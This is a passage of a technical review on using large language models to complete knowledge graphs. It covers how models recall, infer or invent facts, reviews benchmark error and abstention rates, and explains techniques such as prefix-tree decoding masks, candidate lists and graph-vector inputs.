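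AgREE's 45.2% is evidence of a third ability, finding the answer and reading it. Asked about the cast of the 2025 Thai series *Us*, the system found nothing useful on Wikipedia, turned to a web search and copied out the names. This is a good way to add recent facts to a graph, but it does not help with facts that nobody has written down. The test also does not fully rule out memory, since one of its entities is an anime series adapted from a light novel, and the LLM could have learned the genre from older text about the book.

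LLMs without search do very badly on recent facts. *Composition Collapse* (2026) reports that their reliability on single-fact questions fell by 55 to 72 points when the facts dated from after every model's training cutoff. The test had only 31 new facts, each worded in four ways, but the drop is far too large to be explained by the small sample. This confirms that an LLM answering from memory, as in most plain-prompting tests, mostly recalls facts rather than inferring them.

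A test built on recent facts has to be replaced with each generation of models, because newer models may have seen those facts in training. *Beyond Known Facts* (Amalvy and Huang, 2026) avoids this by using predicted facts. A program learns rules from the dated facts in YAGO 4.5 and uses them to predict facts for 2026, and an LLM writes a description of each one. This produces 4,200 facts that no model can have seen. An LLM-based system did worse at extracting these facts from their descriptions than at extracting known facts. Remembering a fact thus seems to help a model even when the text states it. The invented events may also read oddly, which could explain part of the drop. The test covers only extraction, which is an easier task than completion.

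Two other results are evidence against assuming that every good score comes from memory. In *Bridging Graph Structure and Knowledge-Guided Editing for Interpretable Temporal Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2026), LLMs asked directly about dated political events ranked the right answer first only 5.2% of the time on one graph and 4.6% on another. LLMs apparently remember few facts about who met whom on a given day. However, a low score is only weak evidence of this, because a question such as "Trump, meet with, ?" has so many right answers.

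The other result comes from *Exploring Graph Learning Tasks with Pure LLMs* (2025), which tested a tuned LLaMA-2-13B on sorting papers in citation graphs by subject. The LLM's accuracy was 75.5% on the standard set and 76.0% on papers from 2023, which are newer than the model, while a graph neural network with no pretraining fell from 69.9% to 65.3%. Memory gave the LLM no advantage there, but a paper's subject can usually be inferred from its text. Naming a company's founder usually requires knowing a specific fact, so the result is weak evidence about link prediction.

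### Asking for the inference itself

All of these tests measure inference indirectly, as the performance that remains when a model can't rely on memory. A more direct test is to give a model the premises and ask for the conclusion. Kocijan, Jang and Lukasiewicz (2024) did this in *Pre-training and Diagnosing Knowledge Base Completion Models*, which extends earlier work by Kocijan and Lukasiewicz on pretraining small networks with facts. For example, if Alan Turing lived in the United Kingdom and the UK is in Europe, then he lived in Europe. To reach this conclusion, a model has to know that "the United Kingdom" and "UK" are the same place and combine the two facts.

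The pretrained networks did well on standard benchmarks but could not make such deductions, and their answers changed when a question used a synonym or the inverse relation. They also kept giving answers that matched gender stereotypes after receiving contrary evidence, so what they had learned in pretraining outweighed the facts supplied. These are small networks, and their failures need not carry over to LLMs. But *Composition Collapse* found a related weakness in LLMs, which could reliably answer questions about several individual facts and still fail a question that required chaining those facts together. It did not test chains of new facts supplied in the prompt, which would come closest to the task of completing a private graph.

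Another approach is to pretrain a language model so that it learns the language but not the facts. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes doing this with a program that replaces the names of people, places and events in the pretraining text with placeholders. The program also replaces the names in each question and restores them in the answer. This method renames entities in pretraining, rather than only at test time as Sakai and colleagues do. That avoids the main flaw of their method, because the model has no old associations with a name to overcome. If a completion method built on such a model beat TransE, it could not be because the model remembered facts about the entities.

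## How and how often language models supply false facts

When a language model can neither recall nor infer a fact, it usually gives an answer anyway, and a false answer reads just like a true one. The share of wrong answers depends heavily on the question. In the tests described here, it ranges from about 2%, when an LLM wrote down facts of its own choosing, to 92%, when a smaller model had to name the city where each of 100 people died, some of whom had no recorded place of death.

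### Six kinds of false answer

| Kind of error | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invented entity | (Tomb Raider soundtrack, record label, "Tomb Raider: Original Motion Picture Soundtrack") | No such record label exists; the right answer is Milan Records |
| Real entity in a false fact | (Kate Winslet, spouse, Jamie Foxx) | Both are real actors, but they are not married |
| Wrong type | (Reading, location, Jamie Foxx) | The relation needs a place, and Foxx is a person |
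| Outdated fact | (Eurozone, number of members, 20) | This was true until Bulgaria joined in January 2026 |
| Answer where none exists | (Mauritius, shares a land border with, Madagascar) | Mauritius is an island country |
| False "yes" | Accepting "A member of the Theophrastaceae is a pistachio tree" | The pistachio belongs to another plant family |

Lo and Lim (2023) report the first three errors, made by OpenAI models of that year, in *On Exploring the Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs*. The question about Mauritius comes from the contest task description published by AKBC (2026), a workshop on automated knowledge base construction. The answer "Madagascar" and the Eurozone example are invented. The last error is Mistral-7B's, from the test by Ieng and colleagues.

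Some of these errors are easier to catch than others. A program can reject the triple about Reading by looking up which types of entity the relation allows. The same check would pass the triple about Winslet, since either actor could be somebody's spouse. One answer can also contain two errors, as with the soundtrack, which is invented and also of the wrong type, because the question asked for a record label.

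A model asked to judge a proposed triple may wrongly answer "yes". In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) asked Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model from 2025, eight times whether each candidate had won an award. In pairs of one real and one false winner, the real winner had the larger share of "yes" answers only about 75% of the time. Random replies would give 50%.

Two kinds of correct answer look like errors when a program compares them with the graph. One is a true fact that the graph lacks, which standard scoring counts as wrong. For example, all three models that Lo and Lim tested correctly gave the California Institute of the Arts as the place where Tim Burton studied, but DBpedia did not list it. The other is the right entity under another name, such as "The Big Apple" for New York City, which fails an exact comparison.

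Lo and Lim hid the tails of 100 DBpedia triples and marked the models' answers by hand, first requiring a match with DBpedia and then requiring only that the answer be true. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 68.1% to 87.3%, so about three fifths of the answers that the strict rule rejected were correct. ChatGPT's rose only from 64.5% to 67.2%, so a mismatch with DBpedia was much stronger evidence of a false answer for ChatGPT than for GPT-4. An out-of-graph answer, one that matches no entity in the graph, may also be correct, because the entity may be real but missing from the graph.

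### Facts that training text rarely mentions

*Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) groups the causes of hallucination by whether they lie in the training data, in the training or in how the model produces an answer. False triples have causes at all three stages.

The main cause in the training data is that some facts appear rarely. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining would produce false facts even if the text contained no errors. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model that has not learned a person's birthday can only guess. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The argument assumes that the model answers every question. It fits relations such as birthday better than those such as nationality,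 where a person's name and employer make some answers much more likely than others.

Early tests of language models largely missed this problem because they asked about well-known subjects. LAMA, a widely used test set, contains only facts about subjects that have a Wikipedia page. In *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion*, Veseli, Singhania and colleagues (2023) replaced it with WD-Known, a random sample of about 4 million Wikidata facts. They sorted BERT's answers by confidence and measured how many facts it could supply with 90% of them correct. In *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT*, Veseli, Razniewski and colleagues (2023) later did the same with the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

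| Relation | BERT, well-known subjects | BERT, random subjects | GPT-3, random subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native language | 68% | 61% | 70% |
| Official language | 37% | 25% | 24% |
| Has capital | 60% | 1% | 31% |
| Developed by | 64% | 4% | 11% |

For capitals and developers, BERT lost nearly all its usable answers when the subjects were chosen at random. GPT-3 recovered some of them, but its larger size did not help with official languages. Results for native languages hardly dropped, which suggests that the models were answering from something other than stored facts about each person.

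*CLADE* (2026) measured the effect of missing text more directly, for drugs. It took 1,800 facts from the biomedical graph PrimeKG about diseases that a drug treats, treats off-label or makes worse, and sorted them by whether the drug's Wikipedia article names the disease. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, got 65.7% right when the article named the disease and 32.0% when it did not. Half of the facts in the first group concern a drug's main use, the easiest relation, compared with 29% in the second. But the gap also appears within that relation alone, where accuracy was 84.2% against 44.0%.

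Even 32% may overstate what the model knows, because some right answers are lucky guesses. *CLADE* corrects for this in a test of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which chose the true disease from five options. On the facts that the articles did not name, it was right 25.1% of the time, where guessing gives 20%:

share known = (0.251 − 0.200) / (1 − 0.200) = 6.4%

If Qwen2.5-7B chose among the same five options, the correction would lower its scores to about 57% for facts in the article and 15% for other facts. A completion question doesn't list options, so a guess would succeed less often.

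### Gaps that lie next to each other

A model's gaps also cluster. Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Homophily in Large Language Models*, turned triples from five graphs into sentences and had five LLMs, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each one true or false. All the sentences were true, so the share of "true" labels among an entity's triples served as its knowledge score. For each entity, Sahu and colleagues then calculated

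similarity to neighbours = 1 − the average difference between its score and each neighbour's score

An entity that scores 0.8 and has neighbours that score 0.9 and 0.6 differs from them by 0.15 on average, which gives it a similarity of 0.85. Most entities had a similarity of around 0.8. The average similarity was higher than when Sahu and colleagues replaced the neighbours with the same number of random entities. In one graph, countries formed a region with uniformly high scores, and the players and events of old football tournaments formed a region with low scores.

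Part of this similarity comes from the measure itself. Two neighbours share at least one triple, and its label counts towards both their scores, whereas two random entities usually share none. A model that labels everything true would also score well, because the test contained no false sentences.

A second experiment suffers less from the first problem. Sahu and colleagues trained a network to predict entity scores from the text and from neighbouring entities, then used it to find triples that two small LLMs did not recognise. On average, 61.2% of the triples it chose were unrecognised, compared with 57.4% for a network that used only the text and 54.4% for a random choice. Neighbouring entities therefore give some information about which triples a model recognises, but not much.

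Llama3-8B failed to recognise 81.9% of randomly chosen triples from PharmKG, a biomedical graph, and 36.5% of triples from T-REx, which holds general Wikipedia facts. An average error rate can also hide large differences within a graph. If a model is wrong about one player in an obscure tournament, it is probably wrong about other players too, and the graph is likely to be missing facts in the same areas.

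### Guesses from names

BERT did so well on native language because a person's name often points to a country, and the country to a language. Veseli and colleagues presume that GPT-3 also often inferred native languages from names alone. Guessing this way works well on average, but for someone born in Chicago to Italian parents it gives the wrong language, a false fact that looks plausible because it is of the right type.

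Other cues work in the same way. Similar venue names misled the system of Bui and colleagues, and small completion networks followed gender stereotypes in tests by Kocijan and colleagues. Facts that contradict such cues are often the ones worth recording, because a user could guess the others.

### Training and scoring that reward a guess

Kalai and colleagues also explain why later training does not remove false answers. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none, so guessing is always the better strategy. Developers who tune models to do well on such tests train them to guess.

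They propose a test that states how sure the model should be before it answers and sets the penalty for errors to match. If the threshold is t, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and abstaining scores 0. When t is 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 50% sure should then abstain, because its expected score from answering is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 9 = −4 points. At 95% sure, the expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so the model should answer.

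The usual measures for link prediction don't show how often a model supplies false facts, because they require a rank for every entity and so give the model no way to abstain. The AKBC contest accepts an empty answer but treats errors leniently. If the right answer is an empty list, an empty reply scores 1 and any other reply scores 0. If an answer exists, an empty reply scores 0, the same as a wrong one. For a question with at most one answer, a system therefore does best to name its top candidate whenever that candidate is likelier than the empty list. If it puts the chance of an empty list at 10% and its top candidate at 15%, naming the candidate gives the higher expected score, even though it would add a false triple 85% of the time.

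*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests models on rarely documented facts that have several verified answers. Its scoring rule is stricter about incorrect additions, so a partly correct reply fails if it includes one wrong answer. A reply with no correct answer also fails, so guessing cannot lower the score of a model that recalls none of them.

Training can also make a model worse at producing facts it had learned. Khalil and Mourad asked models for the areas of 100 places before and after instruction tuning, accepting any figure within 5% of the right one. Gemma-3-27B gave the right area for 88 places before tuning and 59 after. The tuned model did no better (58) when given the same unfinished sentence as the untuned one. The right figure appeared at least once in 8 to 12 attempts for 95% of the places before tuning and 69% afterwards.

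Khalil and Mourad take this as a sign that the tuned model forgot facts. The tuned model may also still store the facts but rarely output them. In either case, the loss depends on how the developer tuned the model. The loss was 29 points for Gemma-3-27B but 8 for both Mistral-Nemo and Gemma-2-27B, the previous generation of Gemma at the same size.

### Questions that have no answer

A query such as (Barack Obama, city of death, ?) presupposes that an answer exists. Examples in the prompt can reinforce this. In the standard prompt of the GPT-3 study, all eight solved examples had an answer. Veseli and colleagues also tried a prompt in which half the examples were questions GPT-3 could not answer, with "Don't know" given as the response. With this prompt, the share of native languages GPT-3 could supply at 95% precision rose from 22% to 56%, but the share of spoken languages it could supply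 at 90% precision fell from 47% to 4%. They found no consistent pattern across relations.

The yearly LM-KBC challenge, which Bui and colleagues entered in 2026 when AKBC hosted it, deliberately includes unanswerable questions. Its best scores can't be read as a trend because the relations and the permitted models have changed. According to LM-KBC's *Knowledge Base Construction from Pre-trained Language Models*, the 2023 open-track winner reached an average F1 of 0.701 over 21 relations. Kalo, Razniewski and colleagues (2025), in *LM-KBC 2025*, report a best score of 0.444 on six harder relations, with all entrants limited to Qwen3-8B. In 2026 the relations stayed the same but the rules allowed larger models, and Khalil and Mourad scored 0.684.

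City of death is the most informative of the six relations, since many of the people are alive or have no recorded place of death. Each person has at most one right answer, so a system's published scores show which kinds of error it made. The scoring program appears to give full precision to an empty reply, and full recall to any reply when no city is on record. Recall minus F1 is therefore the share of people for whom the system named a city when none is on record, and precision minus F1 is the share for whom it left out a recorded city. The table applies this to 100 people per test, assuming that no system named more than one city per person.

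| System | Right city or rightly blank | City named, none on record | Wrong city | Blank, city on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 baseline, Qwen3-8B | 8 | 57 | 35 | 0 |
| 2025 winner, Qwen3-8B | 56 | 8 | 7 | 29 |
| Khalil and Mourad 2026, Gemma-3-27B | 57 | 6 | 4 | 33 |

The baseline named a city for every person, including all 57 for whom the graph has none. The 2025 winner, which combined many replies to each question, left 49 of those 57 blank. These blanks counted as correct, so only about 7 of its 56 correct results were actual cities. It named about 22 cities in all. Two thirds of the facts it would have added to the graph were therefore false, although its published precision was 0.85. Nearly all its improvement over the baseline came from leaving questions blank.

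Khalil and Mourad use a similar approach and add a separate question about whether the person is dead. Far more texts mention that someone has died than say where, so a model can often answer whether a person is dead when it can't answer where they died. The prompt asks about 1 July 2026, but Gemma 3 came out in 2025, so it will report anyone who died in between as living unless it guesses correctly. Their system names a city only if at least 40% of 128 replies agree on it.

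Over all six relations, about 95 of the 475 test questions have no answer. The system left 89% of these blank and gave false answers to about ten. Of all its blanks, 72% were right, so it also left blank about 33 questions that have answers. City of death accounts for 33 such blanks, so the system withheld few, if any, existing answers on the other relations.

Bui and colleagues' system for the same contest checks whether an answer exists before naming one. When they tested it without that check, F1 fell from 0.50 to 0.36 for city of death and from 0.76 to 0.57 for a company's stock exchange, because Mistral-24B supplied places of death for living people and stock exchange listings for private companies.

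### Filling real gaps in Wikidata

The contest draws its questions from Wikidata entries that have already been filled in or checked. Veseli and colleagues tried the harder task of filling gaps in Wikidata. They first tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on facts that Wikidata already contained. Averaged over relations, 53% of GPT-3's answers were right, compared with 49% of GPT-4's and 28% of ChatGPT's.

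They therefore kept only GPT-3's most confident answers. For each relation, they chose a confidence cut-off above which 75% to 95% of answers about known facts were correct, then applied it to subjects for which Wikidata lacked the fact. Crowd workers with access to web search judged 800 of the new answers, about 50 for each of the 16 best relations.

| Relation | Statements GPT-3 could add | Judged correct or likely |
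|---|---|---|
| Language a work is written in | 18.2 million | 92% |
| Spoken language | 4.1 million | 92% |
| Native language | 3.9 million | 82% |
| Named after | 105,000 | 64% |
| Country of origin | 66,000 | 30% |
| Owned by | 25,000 | 24% |
| Has capital | 107 | 14% |

Veseli and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 could add 27 million statements to Wikidata at 90% precision. The 90% is an average weighted by the size of each relation, so it mostly reflects the language of written works. The unweighted average over the 16 relations is 74%. The count also includes answers that the workers rated only "likely", which favours guesses based on names. Even at 90% precision, about 2.7 million of the new statements would be false. Veseli and colleagues note that the knowledge base YAGO owed part of its success to accuracy above 95%, and that Google kept its Knowledge Vault out of production partly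 because it fell short of 99%.

GPT-3's confident answers about capitals were mostly right when Wikidata already had the capital, but 86% of them were wrong when it did not. Wikidata records the capitals of well-known countries and regions, so the subjects without a recorded capital are probably obscure or have none. A model's precision on recorded facts can thus be a very poor guide to its precision on missing ones.

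These rates are for models from 2022 and 2023, and later models make fewer errors. The lesson about gaps applies to newer models too, because it comes from which facts a graph tends to lack.

### Error and abstention rates in 2025 models

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on random Wikidata entities. Each question names an entity and three relations, and asks for about 200 words covering them. For the actor Robin Williams, the relations might be his occupation, place of birth and children. Programs first check whether the model abstained, then compare the reply with the entity's Wikipedia description to see whether it is about the right entity, and finally check the three facts.

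| Model | Abstained | Wrong subject matter, of replies attempted | Wrong subject matter, of all questions | Wrong or missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.1% | 8.2% | 7.4% | 23.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 49.7% | 7.7% | 3.9% | 28.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3% | 10.8% | 10.8% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.9% | 10.3% | 6.5% | 28.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0% | 14.2% | 13.9% | 27.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.2% | 43.6% | 30.0% | 52.5% |
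| Gemma-2-9B | 2.5% | 60.2% | 58.7% | 51.7% |

Abstention rates vary widely among models of similar ability. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described the right entity for 38.8% of the questions, but Gemma-2-9B wrote false descriptions about twice as often because it almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini abstained too often, declining half the questions.

The larger models rarely confused the entity with another but still got many details wrong. About 40% of the proprietary models' replies that the programs fact-checked had exactly one wrong fact out of three. Such replies are a problem for graph completion because the correct facts make the false one more believable.

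These rates have several limitations. The last column overstates how much the models got wrong because it counts omitted facts as errors. The check on subject matter agreed with human judges only 79% of the time, so a difference of two or three points between the top models means little. An abstention earns one of the three possible points, so answering scores better than abstaining when a model would get more than one fact right on average. The test also includes no questions without an answer, because each relation comes from a fact in Wikidata.

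The newest model in this test is GPT-5, from August 2025, so the figures do not cover the strongest models of late 2026. The closest evidence for newer models is the autumn 2026 test by Giordano and Razniewski. It measured how much a model leaves out when it is not asked about a particular fact, so its low coverage figures are weak evidence of how often the same models would give a false answer when asked for a specific missing fact.

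### GPTKB: a knowledge base written by a model

The lowest error rate comes from a project in which an LLM wrote a whole knowledge base. In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) extracted 100 million triples from GPT-4.1 for $14,000. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) then built GPTKB 2.0 from GPT-5.1. The program first asks the model for facts about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then does the same for every entity named in the answers. After 70 days it had 38.4 million triples on 1.6 million entities.

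Much of the work goes into recognizing when different names refer to the same entity. GPTKB 2.0 compares each new name, in the context of its triple, with similar entries it already holds. It lists 30 members of the Eurozone, which has 21. Hu and colleagues attribute most of the surplus to the model mixing countries with their governments. A version they built for comparison, which treats every distinct name as a separate entity, listed 365 members.

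To measure accuracy, Hu and colleagues had people check 200 random triples against web pages and had an LLM with web search check 1,000. A companion paper, *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), also reports the LLM's verdicts when it was given each triple without the description of its subject.

| Judge | True | Plausible | Implausible | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 200 triples | 94.5% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
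| LLM, 1,000 triples | 92.8% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| LLM without descriptions | 80.0% | 10.3% | 2.0% | 7.7% |

The 2% represents four triples, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 1% to 5%. At 2%, the knowledge base would contain about 770,000 false triples. The last row shows that a verdict can depend on knowing which entity a name refers to. "Munich" is the name of both a city and a 2005 film, so a fact about the film looks false to a reader thinking of the city.

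About 37% of GPTKB's entities are absent from Wikidata. In the sample, people could confirm that 90.5% of these exist and found no evidence for 4.6%, compared with 2% in the knowledge base as a whole. So when GPT-5.1 names an entity that a graph does not list, the entity is usually real.

### Why GPTKB's precision does not carry over to completion

In GPTKB, the model selected which facts to state. If it could recall a composer's nationality and two of her works but not where she died, it could write those three triples and leave out the fourth. A completion query specifies which fact is missing, so the model may have to supply one it would have left out.

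As an invented example, suppose there are 100 facts to state about the composer, and the model would be right 95% of the time on 30 of them and 20% of the time on the other 70. If it lists only the 30, its precision is 95%. If it has to answer all 100, its precision is (0.95 × 30 + 0.20 × 70) / 100 = 42.5%. But a graph's editors draw on the same encyclopedias and news reports that the model was pretrained on, so the graph probably holds most of the 30 already. Queries about its gaps would then come mostly from the other 70, where the model's precision is 20%.

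GPTKB was also an easier task because GPT-5.1 could use any relation to state a fact. It used about 207,600 of them, including one for a place's distance to Dresden. Someone completing Wikidata or a company's own graph has a fixed list of relations, and GPT-5.4 did worse with such a list in Giordano and Razniewski's tests. Almost three fifths of GPTKB's triples also end in a plain value, such as a date or a postal code, rather than an entity, and link prediction tests leave such triples out.

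Hu and colleagues' comparison of models shows that a model with weaker knowledge can still reach high precision by giving few facts. They asked three models for facts about 100 entities and judged 200 triples without descriptions. GPT-5-nano, the smallest model, had the highest precision, with 86.5% of triples true, but it gave a median of only 8 triples per entity. GPT-5.1 gave a median of 47, and 83.5% were true. GPT-5-mini, which is more capable than GPT-5-nano, gave 33, and 70.5% were true.

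GPT-5's result in KGHaluBench suggests the same. When the question named the entity and the relations, GPT-5 lost 23.9% of the points for wrong or missing facts, whereas 2% of GPT-5.1's triples in GPTKB were false. The models are closely related, but the comparison is loose because KGHaluBench penalises omissions and GPTKB does not.

Researchers could test this directly with little effort by taking entities from GPTKB, asking GPT-5.1 to fill in relations it had not mentioned for them, and having the same judges check the answers. The difference between the two precision figures would measure how much of the 94.5% comes from the model's freedom to leave out facts.

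## Restricting the answer and supplying graph context

Developers try to make an LLM's answers to completion questions more reliable by limiting the names the model can write or by adding information from the graph to its input. Many recent systems do both. Researchers have judged these systems almost entirely by how high they rank the expected answer, which is weak evidence of how many false facts they would add to a graph.

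### Blocking names that the graph lacks

An LLM writes one token at a time, so a program can block an unlisted name before the model finishes it. The program first arranges the names of all the graph's entities in a prefix tree, in which names that begin with the same tokens share a branch. An end marker closes each name. For an invented graph with only three entities, the tree looks like this:

- "Apple"
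  - "Inc", then ".", then the end marker (Apple Inc.)
  - "Records", then the end marker (Apple Records)
- "IBM", then the end marker (IBM)

At each step, the program checks which tokens continue a branch and masks all the others. Peng, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *NaviGATE*, use this method to complete graphs whose entities have pictures as well as text. They define the mask M, and the probability of the next token w, as

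M(w) = 0 if the text so far, followed by w, begins an entity's name; otherwise M(w) = −∞

P(w) = e^(z(w) + M(w)) / Σ e^(z(v) + M(v))

Here z(w) is the LLM's raw score for token w, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Adding −∞ to a token's score makes its probability exactly zero. The probabilities of the allowed tokens are then rescaled to sum to one, keeping their original proportions. The table traces the question (Steve Jobs, founded, ?) through the tree, with invented probabilities.

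| Text so far | Probabilities before the mask | Probabilities after the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "Apple" 0.50, "Pixar" 0.30, "IBM" 0.05, others 0.15 | "Apple" 0.91, "IBM" 0.09 |
| Apple | "Computer" 0.60, "Inc" 0.25, "Records" 0.05, others 0.10 | "Inc" 0.83, "Records" 0.17 |
| Apple Inc | "." 0.70, others 0.30 | "." 1.00 |
| Apple Inc. | End marker 0.90, others 0.10 | End marker 1.00 |

Multiplying the probabilities along each branch gives 0.76 for Apple Inc., 0.15 for Apple Records and 0.09 for IBM. The mask helped here because the model gave a higher probability to the company's older name, "Apple Computer", and the tree allowed only names in the graph. The mask also blocked Pixar, which Jobs helped to found, because Pixar is not in this graph.

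The same graph gives a worse result for (Bill Gates, founded, ?). Without the mask, the model would probably write "Microsoft", which is true, and a program could easily flag it as an out-of-graph answer. With the mask, the model has to write Apple Inc., Apple Records or IBM, all of which are false. The mask prevents out-of-graph answers but still allows false triples about listed entities, such as a marriage between two actors who never married. The model also cannot abstain unless the developer adds a branch for abstention to the tree.

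Peng and colleagues measured the effect of the mask on MKG-W, a graph of 15,000 entities, using an open model with 8 billion parameters. Without the mask, Hits@1 fell from 36.1 to 34.8, a difference of about 110 of 8,548 questions, and MRR fell from 0.408 to 0.395. Their prompt lists 20 candidates, which already steers the model towards valid names, so a mask might help more in a system without such a list.

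A prefix tree can also contain chains of facts. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses one to answer questions over a graph. The tree contains every chain of one or two triples that starts at the entity in the question. A tuned Llama model has to write a chain from the tree before it proposes an answer. A general LLM then reads ten chains with their proposed answers and gives the final reply.

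Asked who Niall Ferguson's wife was, the tuned model without the tree wrote a chain of made-up facts ending in the wrong name. With the tree, it went from Ferguson to his son Thomas and then to Thomas's other parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali, the correct answer. The tree also prevents correct answers reached through false reasoning. Without it, the model correctly answered that the American footballer JaMarcus Russell comes from Mobile, but wrote in its chain that he was born in Tampa.

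Luo and colleagues checked only the chains behind correct answers. With the tree, all of these chains existed in the graph, compared with 48.1% without it on the harder of two test sets. On that test set, the full system's precision was 61.1%, so on average nearly two fifths of its answers were wrong. A chain of true facts can still support a false conclusion, since two people can have a child without being married. The tree also contains only facts already in the graph, so in completion it can supply evidence for a missing triple but not the triple itself.

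### Choosing from a short list

A candidate list restricts the answer much more tightly than a tree of all names. A retriever, usually an embedding or graph model, ranks every entity, and the LLM chooses among the top few, much as BERT-size models do when they re-rank. KICGPT (2023) adds context from the graph to the prompt and has an LLM reorder the candidates without fine-tuning. KC-GenRe also uses an LLM to re-rank retrieved candidates, and KGR3 (2025) adds a reasoning step between retrieval and re-ranking.

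*Filter-then-Generate* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much each part of such a system contributes. RotatE picks 20 candidates, and a tuned LLaMA2-7B is prompted to select exactly one. The table gives results on FB15k-237, including those with two additions to the input that the sections below explain.

| Version | MRR | Hits@1 |
|---|---|---|
| RotatE alone | 0.338 | 24.1 |
| Tuned LLM, no list | 0.238 | 16.5 |
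| Tuned LLM with the list | 0.363 | 27.9 |
| With the list and neighbours as text | 0.374 | 29.5 |
| With the list and a graph vector | 0.382 | 30.6 |
| With all three | 0.392 | 32.1 |

The list raised the LLM's MRR by 0.125, but most of that gain came from RotatE, because the LLM's choices improved on RotatE's own ranking by only 0.025.

The retriever also limits the result, as it does for BERT-size re-rankers. RotatE places the expected answer in its top ten for 53.3% of FB15k-237 questions, so a list of 20 contains it at least that often. The full system ranked it first for 32.1%, so the LLM picked it in at most 60% of the cases where the list contained it. When the list lacks the expected answer, the LLM is still instructed to choose from it, which produces a false triple unless the chosen entity is a true answer missing from the graph.

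A longer candidate list is more likely to include a right answer, but it also adds plausible wrong ones. In Filter-then-Generate, the number of candidates made little difference. In NaviGATE, going from 10 to 20 raised MRR from 0.391 to 0.408, while 30 or 40 lowered it slightly. Using a better graph model to choose the candidates is a more effective way to include right answers. *LLM-Based Knowledge Graph Completion Combining Discrete Structural Coding with Similar Entity Information* (2026) introduces CoSC, which takes 20 candidates from AdaProp, a graph neural network from 2023. The list contains at least one right answer for 79.72% of CoSC's questions, so even a perfect LLM could not answer the remaining fifth.

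NaviGATE combines a list with a tree of all the names in the graph, so the model can still write a name that the list omits. During training, the model makes predictions from one prompt with the list and one without. Training strengthens the list's influence on the prediction when the list contains the right answer, and otherwise pulls the prediction towards the one made without the list.

Peng and colleagues report that this last step adds 1.1 points of Hits@1 on questions whose answer is missing from the list, but their figures must include other questions. The system moves the one name it generates to the top of the retriever's ranking and leaves the others in order, so an answer from outside the top 20 either becomes first or stays outside the top ten. Hits@1 and Hits@10 would therefore be equal on such questions, but the published values without the step are 35.0 and 48.2. The only evidence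 that the model can recover a missing answer is therefore a few hand-picked examples.

### Neighbours in the prompt

The simplest way to give an LLM some of the graph's structure is to list an entity's neighbours. In a further experiment with KG-LLM, Yao and colleagues sampled five neighbours of the entity in the question, excluding the answer. For Steve Jobs, the prompt lists Steve Wozniak, USA, Bill Gates, male and California, and the model has to complete "Steve Jobs founded".

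Adding five neighbours to the prompt raised KG-LLaMA2-13B's Hits@1 from 26.8 to 31.5 on WN18RR and from 9.5 to 13.3 on YAGO3-10, though the WN18RR figure is still well below RotatE's 42.8. The prompt omits the relations between entities, so the model has to infer how, for example, Bill Gates is linked to Steve Jobs. Entities in WN18RR have about four links on average, so five neighbours cover most of what it records about an entity, but only a small part of what FB15k-237 records.

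Choosing relevant neighbours matters more on a dense graph. Filter-then-Generate writes out whole triples and keeps only those whose RotatE vectors are similar enough to the question's. Liu and colleagues compared this selection method with simpler ones on FB15k-237.

| Neighbour text in the prompt | MRR |
|---|---|
| Selected triples | 0.392 |
| Everything within two links | 0.382 |
| All direct neighbours | 0.368 |
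| Neighbours from a random walk | 0.356 |
| None | 0.382 |

None of the prompts with unselected neighbour text did better than a prompt with no neighbour text, and two did worse. Irrelevant triples seem to interfere with the model's predictions.

Describing an entity by its neighbours also takes a lot of text. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Self-supervised Quantized Representation for Seamlessly Integrating Knowledge Graphs with Large Language Models* that describing an FB15k-237 entity by a 20% sample of its neighbours within two links takes about 3,000 tokens on average. Describing the entity in a question and 20 candidate answers this way would take about 63,000 tokens.

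### Graph vectors as input

An embedding model has already compressed an entity's links into one vector, so another option is to give that vector to the LLM. The LLM's own token vectors have a different length and meaning, so a small added network has to translate. KoPA, from 2024, does this for the vectors of a triple's entities and relation and places the results in front of the text as a prefix. Filter-then-Generate needs only one extra vector for each question:

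s = W · (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

The vectors e₁ to eₙ are the RotatE vectors of the selected neighbours, and the learned matrix W converts their average to the size of a token vector. Adding this one vector to the candidate list raised MRR on FB15k-237 from 0.363 to 0.382, more than the neighbour text did.

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025) object in *ReaLM* that KoPA's design does not support ranking. KoPA can rank in principle, but only slowly, because it judges one triple at a time, as KG-BERT does. Another drawback of a vector prefix is that the LLM can read the vector but can't output one, so its answer still has to be a name or a yes or no.

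### Spelling an entity in codes

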